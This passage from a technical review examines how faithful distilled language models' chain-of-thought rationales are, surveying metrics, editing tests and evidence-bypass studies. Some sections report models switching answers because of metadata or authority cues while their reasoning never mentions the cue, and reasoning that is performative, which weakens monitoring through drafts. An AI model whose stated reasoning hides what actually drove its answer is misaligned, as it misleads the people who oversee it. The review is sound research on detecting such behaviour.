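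Sound correction therefore explains some of the insensitivity, especially in maths and programming, but probably not most of it.

It also matters whether the student corrects a false premise in writing before it answers. If it does, the answer may still depend on the rationale, and a researcher could check by editing the correction too. If the student answers without writing anything more, the answer may be right, but the rationale doesn't show the reasoning that produced it. That is still a concern for anyone who reads rationales to find out how a model reached its answers.

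Researchers can also avoid false premises. The farm with waist-high tables is unusual but possible, so the student has less reason to reject it. They can also invent the subject of the question, such as a fruit that doesn't exist, so that the student can't already know the answer. Passing this test would show that the student *can* use a rationale, but it might still ignore its rationales when it recognises the question.

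### Testing the metrics themselves

Faithfulness metrics are hard to validate because nobody knows in advance how faithful a real rationale is. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created cases where they had good reason to think they knew how faithful the rationale was.

They gave two copies of a model different false facts, mostly by putting them in the prompt. For example, one copy learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" should be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A metric's "diagnosticity" is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

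$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{score}(\text{faithful}_i) > \text{score}(\text{unfaithful}_i)\big].$$

In the preprint, simulatability scored between 0.005 and 0.077 across four tasks and two models, while a metric that gave random scores without ties would get 0.5. A tie counts as a failure, and simulatability usually produces ties, so these low scores don't mean that it usually rated the wrong explanation higher. Both explanations support "no", so a simulator would predict "no" from either one. Simulatability also can't detect the guessing student, because it depends only on which answer a rationale supports.

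Metrics based on editing did better, but not reliably. One, Filler Tokens, replaces the whole explanation with dots. On the fact-checking task with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, but 0.824 when it recorded how far the answer's probability fell. The probability-based version scored only 0.280 with Gemma-2-9B. The only metric in the preprint that scored above 0.5 on every task with both models rewords the explanation and checks that the answer stays the same. Its scores ranged from 0.509 to 0.609, and three of the eight were too close to 0.5 to rule out chance.

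Some of these failures may come from the test. On one task involving analogies between capital cities, the altered models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time. The alterations may have failed to instill the false facts, leaving even a good metric with nothing to detect.

Zaman and Srivastava's November 2025 version is a little more favourable. Filler Tokens did best overall. Metrics that used probabilities could be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model, but they generally beat those that recorded only whether the answer changed. This suggests measuring the change in the answer's probability as well as the change in accuracy in SCOTT's tests.

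Editing tests can also disagree with each other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to do well on one of four tests and then gave them the others. The tests cut the rationale short, added a mistake, replaced the text with dots, or reworded it without changing its meaning. Training on one test improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases.

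Training on added mistakes made the score on reworded rationales worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model that becomes more sensitive to every change in its rationale will do better on rationales with added mistakes but worse on reworded ones. An editing experiment therefore needs a control that changes only the wording and keeps the meaning. SCOTT's experiments had no such control, so they can't show whether the counterfactual loss made students more sensitive to meaning or to any change at all.

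Other researchers intervene inside the model instead of editing the text, but this can also give misleading results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several metrics on two models after separately establishing which was more faithful. All the metrics distinguished the models, but one that blocked attention ranked them in the wrong order.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (a different team from SCOTT's), compared a model's internal state when it answers immediately with its state when it answers after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the internal state into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers found the features that were active in both runs, removed them from the run with the immediate answer, and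 measured how far the answer's probability fell:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \text{all features}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \text{shared features removed}).$$

Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. But overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the most important features had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

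This is good evidence that similarity between two internal states doesn't establish a causal link, just as agreement between a rationale and an answer doesn't. But $\Delta p$ doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the rationale, because the researchers never edited the rationale. They also kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. The guessing student could do very well on this measure, since the features that led it to "no" before it wrote anything would probably still be active after it wrote its rationale.

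## Reliance on reasoning and evidence in recent distilled models

SCOTT's students wrote a sentence or two before answering. A student trained on the output of a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 may write thousands of words, try several approaches and correct itself. The worry that a student answers from the question alone might no longer apply when it writes this much before answering.

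### Answers before and after reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, asked eight models to answer multiple-choice questions immediately and then again after reasoning. Three were R1-distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's output. Three were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and two were full reasoning models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The questions tested common sense, legal and analytical reasoning, and graduate-level science.

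The R1-distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the full reasoning models. A model that keeps its answer may be using its reasoning only to justify it. By this test, the distilled models appear to rely the least on guessing from keywords, such as answering "no" because of the words "back pain" and "enjoy".

The 65% needs some context, though. This table gives accuracy without reasoning and then with it, for three models of 32 billion parameters:

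| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | Law school reading questions | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 87% → 86% | 69% → 78% | 87% → 82% | 36% → 47% |
| QwQ (full reasoning) | 84% → 87% | 73% → 81% | 85% → 90% | 40% → 64% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (distilled) | 19% → 86% | 47% → 78% | 86% → 86% | 38% → 61% |

CommonsenseQA has five options, so the distilled model's immediate answers were no better than random guesses. A random first answer would differ from the final one 80% of the time, regardless of the reasoning. All three models in the table come from the same base model, so the distilled one probably still had the knowledge but could no longer use it to answer immediately, because its training text always put reasoning first.

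The test therefore shows that distilled models often need to write something before they can answer well. It doesn't show which parts of that text matter, because, unlike tests of the indirect effect, it never swaps one rationale for another.

### Confidence trajectories

To see where the reasoning had its effect, Lewis-Lim and colleagues split each rationale into steps $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and asked for an answer after each one. If $a_f$ is the model's final answer and $x$ the prompt, the confidence after step $i$ is

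$$c_i = P(a_f \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i),$$

calculated over the answer options only. The sequence $c_0, \dots, c_N$ is the confidence trajectory. On the strawberry question, a model that had decided in advance might have confidences in "no" of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97. One that was working out the answer might go from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.97. (These numbers are invented.)

Instruction-tuned models' confidence mostly stayed flat as they reasoned, except on hard science questions. Distilled models became more confident as they reasoned, often with a sharp rise at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the distilled models needed the whole rationale to reach the answer. But a last step that states the conclusion would produce the same rise by itself, so the pattern also fits a student that copies its answer from the final clause of its rationale.

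*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that models often settle on an answer before they write it. The study used the logit lens, which turns a model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. It counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and checked whether the written reasoning had reached that answer yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, internal commitment and written reasoning matched on 61.9% of steps.

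R1 distillation made no consistent difference to the match. It was 71.9% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model and 72.4% for its ordinary Qwen2.5 counterpart. The distilled model did better at 14 billion parameters (55.7% against 50.1%) and worse at 32 billion (55.7% against 66.3%).

In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model kept writing after the readout had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed accuracy. A commitment threshold of 0.3 is low, but thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 gave similar results. A distilled model may therefore need some of its reasoning while much of the rest has no effect on the answer.

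How much of the reasoning matters also depends on the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, for R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, 91–93% of reasoning steps were necessary to the answer in mathematics, but only 36–40% in judging whether a text is positive or negative. The paper attributes the high figures to reinforcement learning. However, R1 models of these sizes are distilled, so the results are better evidence about students trained on R1's text than about reinforcement learning.

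### Reasoning that steers the answer but hides the cue

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading cues to their prompts. One was the Stanford professor's supposed opinion, which Hase and Potts also used, and another was a block of metadata with an answer field. When the model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning gave the cue as a cause.

One of their questions is in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The options include Mexico and "mildred's coffee shop", and the metadata points to the coffee shop. A model could choose the coffee shop because of the metadata but give as its only reason that coffee shops serve great coffee.

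If the cue had settled the answer, we would expect confidence to start high and stay level. The full reasoning models showed this pattern, even when their reasoning acknowledged using the cue. In the two smaller distilled models, confidence in the suggested answer often rose during reasoning that never acknowledged the cue. That reasoning steered the models towards the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from it why they chose that answer.

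This table gives the share of cue-driven switches on CommonsenseQA in which the model acknowledged the cue, adjusted for random changes of answer:

| Model | Metadata | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1% | 2% |
| QwQ-32B | 72% | 42% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2% | 42% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7% | 34% |

The distilled models changed their answers far more often than QwQ in the first test but disclosed the metadata less, so dependence and disclosure are separate properties.

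### Changing the conclusion of a long draft

A sharp rise in confidence at the last step could come from the argument or from the stated conclusion, and editing the conclusion helps show which. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* on four R1-distilled models and two trained with reinforcement learning. These models first write a long thinking draft, then a short explanation and an answer.

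The researchers changed the end of the draft in two ways. The bare edit added a sentence such as "I think B is the most appropriate answer", without giving a reason. The argued edit added a plausible argument by GPT-4o-mini for the wrong option. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the new conclusion. The MMLU questions come from a subset about global facts.

| Model | GPQA, bare | GPQA, argued | MMLU, bare | MMLU, argued |
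|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 7B | 23% | 20% | 86% | 68% |
| R1-distilled, 8B | 41% | 27% | 75% | 30% |
| R1-distilled, 14B | 24% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| R1-distilled, 32B | 17% | 43% | 74% | 90% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 15% | 28% | 42% | 59% |
| QwQ, 32B | 17% | 21% | 10% | 12% |

On the hard science questions in GPQA, the distilled models usually rejected a reversed conclusion that had no supporting argument, so they weren't simply copying the last line. The two larger models followed a conclusion much more often when an argument supported it, as they should if they use the argument. On the factual questions, all four models mostly accepted the conclusion without an argument.

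A low score here isn't necessarily bad, because a draft whose reasoning supports A but whose stated conclusion is B contradicts itself. Xiong and colleagues count a low score as a failure because they want people to be able to monitor and control a model through its draft.

Models also partly decide their answers after the draft. The researchers compared the answers models gave after a short explanation with those they gave immediately after the draft. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, the two agreed 95% of the time on MMLU but only 67% on GPQA, where it wrote about 315 tokens of explanation. When the model was forced to answer immediately, its agreement with the bare conclusion on GPQA rose from 17% to 40%. Someone who read only the draft could therefore miss the reasoning that determined the answer.

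Skywork-OR1 is the 32-billion-parameter distilled model after further reinforcement learning, so comparing the two shows the effect of that training. Averaged over edits with and without an explanation, agreement with the edited draft fell from 40.8% to 29.9% on GPQA and from 81.8% to 49.6% on MMLU.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) found a similar decline with a different test. They placed a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. The model passed if its outputs with and without the argument were both coherent, and if the argument changed its answer or the conclusion of its reasoning. Four R1-distilled models passed in 56% to 64% of cases. In two other model families, adding reinforcement learning after training on written examples lowered the pass rate, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other.

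Most failures were incoherent outputs rather than cases where the argument had no influence, so the score partly measures consistency. Under a literal reading of the formula, a model also fails if it openly corrects the flawed argument and returns to its original answer. Still, both studies suggest that student models trained only to imitate long reasoning follow inserted text more readily than models later trained for correct answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that rewarding only the final answer can raise accuracy without making the answer depend more on the reasoning, and that training on a small set of expert reasoning helps.

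### Correct answers after incorrect traces

A student trained by imitation doesn't always use its reasoning. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained students on short traces that a program could check. One version of each student learned from correct traces, which named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact from a passage. Another learned from traces with the wrong type and the wrong fact. Both versions were trained on correct final answers.

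For example, one passage lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct answer is the History Museum of Armenia. A student trained on incorrect traces quoted a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then still gave the correct answer.

These are the accuracies on CoTemp QA, the dataset of overlapping dates that this question comes from:

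| Student | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

The two small students did best with incorrect traces, but the larger one did worst with them. On a set of web search questions, however, both small students scored higher with correct traces than with incorrect ones (26.3% against 20.3%, and 33.7% against 28.9%). A correct answer doesn't require a correct trace, but the results don't favour incorrect traces in general.

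Unlike SCOTT, the experiment pairs incorrect traces with correct answers, which trains the student to disregard what it has written and almost guarantees some mismatch between trace and answer. The result shows that a student can learn to disregard its trace. It provides little evidence about whether students trained on good reasoning also do so, since the researchers never edited a trace to see whether the answer changed. The traces were also only about 45 tokens long, much shorter than R1's.

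The study did include R1's own traces in a separate comparison, which showed that useful training text can be hard to read. Training on these traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. But when 100 people each rated one of four kinds of trace, R1's scored 3.46 out of 5 for how easy each step was to follow, while the correct template traces scored 4.84.

### Letting the teacher mark the student's own text

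The students discussed so far all learned from text they had not written themselves. At test time they continue their own text, which may contain mistakes that the teacher would never make. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes this mismatch as the weakness of off-policy distillation, in which the teacher writes the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token.

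Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the text the student writes, $\pi_S$ for the student's probabilities and $\pi_T$ for the teacher's. A common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(x) = \text{average over } y \text{ of } \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_{v} \pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over every possible next token. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the student gives "walking" a probability of 0.8 and "bending" 0.2, and the teacher has them the other way round. The divergence at that token is 0.83, and training moves the student towards "bending".

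Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested whether this kind of training makes a student better at using evidence. Their main dataset was QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 research papers on natural language processing. The student was Qwen3-4B, with four billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family.

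For each test question, Xu and colleagues edited the fact in the paper that determined the answer and kept everything else the same. If a paper reports an improvement of 4.2 points, the edited copy might report 2.4 everywhere. A student that reads the paper should now answer 2.4. They call it evidence bypass if the student answered correctly with the original paper and still answers 4.2 with the edited copy. The bypass rate is the share of such cases among the questions that the student answered correctly with the original paper.

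| Training | Accuracy, original papers | Accuracy, edited papers | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Teacher's rationales that reached correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

On-policy distillation gave the highest accuracy on the original papers and the lowest on the edited ones. The bypass rate covers only the questions a student got right, so each student's rate is based on a slightly different set of questions. Multiplying the rate by the student's accuracy on the original papers gives the share of all questions on which the student gave the original correct answer with both the original and the edited paper. That share still nearly doubled, from about 10% to 19%.

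Ordinary distillation on the teacher's rationales moved the student in the same direction, but not as far. The problem therefore isn't specific to on-policy training and could also affect students trained on R1's text.

Other edits helped rule out simpler explanations. Training still helped when the researchers reworded the key passage without changing its meaning, raising accuracy on those papers from 48.7% to 51.9%. When they deleted the passage, the trained student was less likely to say that the paper didn't contain the answer (14.4%, down from 22.0%). The share of the student's relevant claims that the paper supported also fell from 69.8% to 57.0%.

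Xu and colleagues sorted the questions by how strongly the untrained student preferred the original answer without access to the paper. Training increased bypass most where this preference was strongest, from 29% to 49% in the top quarter, compared with 12% to 17% in the bottom quarter.

### Two documents for one question

Each question in the training data came with a single paper. Xu and colleagues prove that a student using only the question could therefore match every prediction of a student that reads the paper, so training on this data can't favour reading the paper. Ordinary rationale distillation has the same flaw, because each question comes with a single rationale.

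Their repair, Evidence-Paired on-policy distillation, gives the student each question twice, with two versions of the paper that support different answers. Call the inputs $x^0$ and $x^1$, and the supported answers $a^0$ and $a^1$. The score $s(a \mid x)$ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The pair loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \max\!\big(0,\; m - s(a^b \mid x^b) + s(a^{1-b} \mid x^b)\big),$$

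and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(x^0) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(x^1)\big] + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}.$$

The margin $m$ was 0.2 and the weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. For each version of the paper, the loss is zero when the supported answer scores at least 0.2 higher than the other one. Suppose the edited paper supports "2.4". If "2.4" scores −1.0 and "4.2" scores −0.9 with that paper, its half of the pair loss is 0.3. If "2.4" rises to −0.7 and "4.2" falls to −1.1, that half is zero.

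A student that ignores the paper gives each answer the same score for both versions, so any lead for "4.2" helps with one version and hurts equally with the other. Its pair loss therefore can't fall below $2m$, or 0.4. This applies SCOTT's pairing logic to documents, and Xu and colleagues also prove the $\ln 2$ bound for two-answer pairs without tags.

SCOTT's [Factual] and [Counterfactual] tags weakened that logic, and the formula here includes no such tag. A student might still learn to recognise edited papers from small oddities in the text and reverse its usual answer when a question has only two possible answers. If the answer is a number or a name, the student would have to read the paper to find the new one.

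The next table compares the full method with versions that lack one of its parts.

| Training | Accuracy, original papers | Accuracy, edited papers | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| With paired papers but no pair loss | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% |
| Paired papers, correct answers only | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% |
| Evidence-Paired distillation | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

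Adding edited papers made the student less likely to repeat the original answer, but it got better at finding the new one only when the pair loss was added. The full method recovered 66% of the accuracy that on-policy distillation had lost on edited papers, and kept 85% of the gain on the original papers. With a smaller student and a second dataset, the recovery ranged from 54% to 62%.

The repair is only partial, because the untrained student was still better at following edited papers (44.5%) and had less bypass (20.1%). Training on paired papers with only the correct answers came close to the full method on both measures, so most of the benefit for evidence use may come from the pairs themselves.

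Showing the teacher the exact passage that determined the answer worked much better. Accuracy rose to 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%. Answer-conditioned rationales do harm, but here the student wrote the text without seeing the hint, which affected only the teacher's scores. However, someone has to mark the passage in every training paper.

### Strong reliance on reasoning, weak reliance on evidence

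Xu and colleagues changed the paper given to the student and let the student write a new response each time. They never edited the student's rationale while keeping the paper fixed, so their results don't show whether the answer followed from the rationale. The pair loss doesn't train the student to answer from its rationale, because it scores each answer directly after the question and the paper, without a rationale. A student could read "2.4" in the paper, answer 2.4 and write an irrelevant rationale, and still do well on both the loss and the bypass test.

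The R1 results concern whether the answer depends on the rationale, and the bypass results concern whether it depends on the evidence at all. A student's answer can depend strongly on its rationale but only weakly on the evidence. Suppose a student reads an article about a farm that grows strawberries on waist-high tables, and is asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking them. The student writes from memory that strawberries grow close to the ground, concludes that picking them means bending, and answers no. This answer could depend entirely on the rationale, so that correcting the false sentence about where the strawberries grow would change it to yes. But editing the article would not change the answer, because the student never used the article.

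More reasoning could even make this worse, if the student uses the extra text to bring up its prior beliefs. Bypass increased more on questions where the student had a strong preference, which fits this explanation, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

Whether the claims in the rationale are true is also a separate question. In the medical audit by Jiang and colleagues, distillation raised the rate of factual errors in the student's reasoning from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation. A student that relied heavily on such reasoning would be more likely to carry its errors into the answer.

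None of these studies measured, in the same model, both whether the reasoning uses the evidence and whether the answer follows the reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested R1-distilled models on multiple-choice questions, and Xu and colleagues tested a Qwen3 student on research papers. One experiment could measure both. The student would write a rationale for a paper and another for a version with one fact changed, then answer using each combination of paper and rationale. Giving it the original paper with the rationale from the edited one would show whether its answer follows the rationale or the paper. Comparing the two rationales would show whether the student had used the changed fact in its reasoning.
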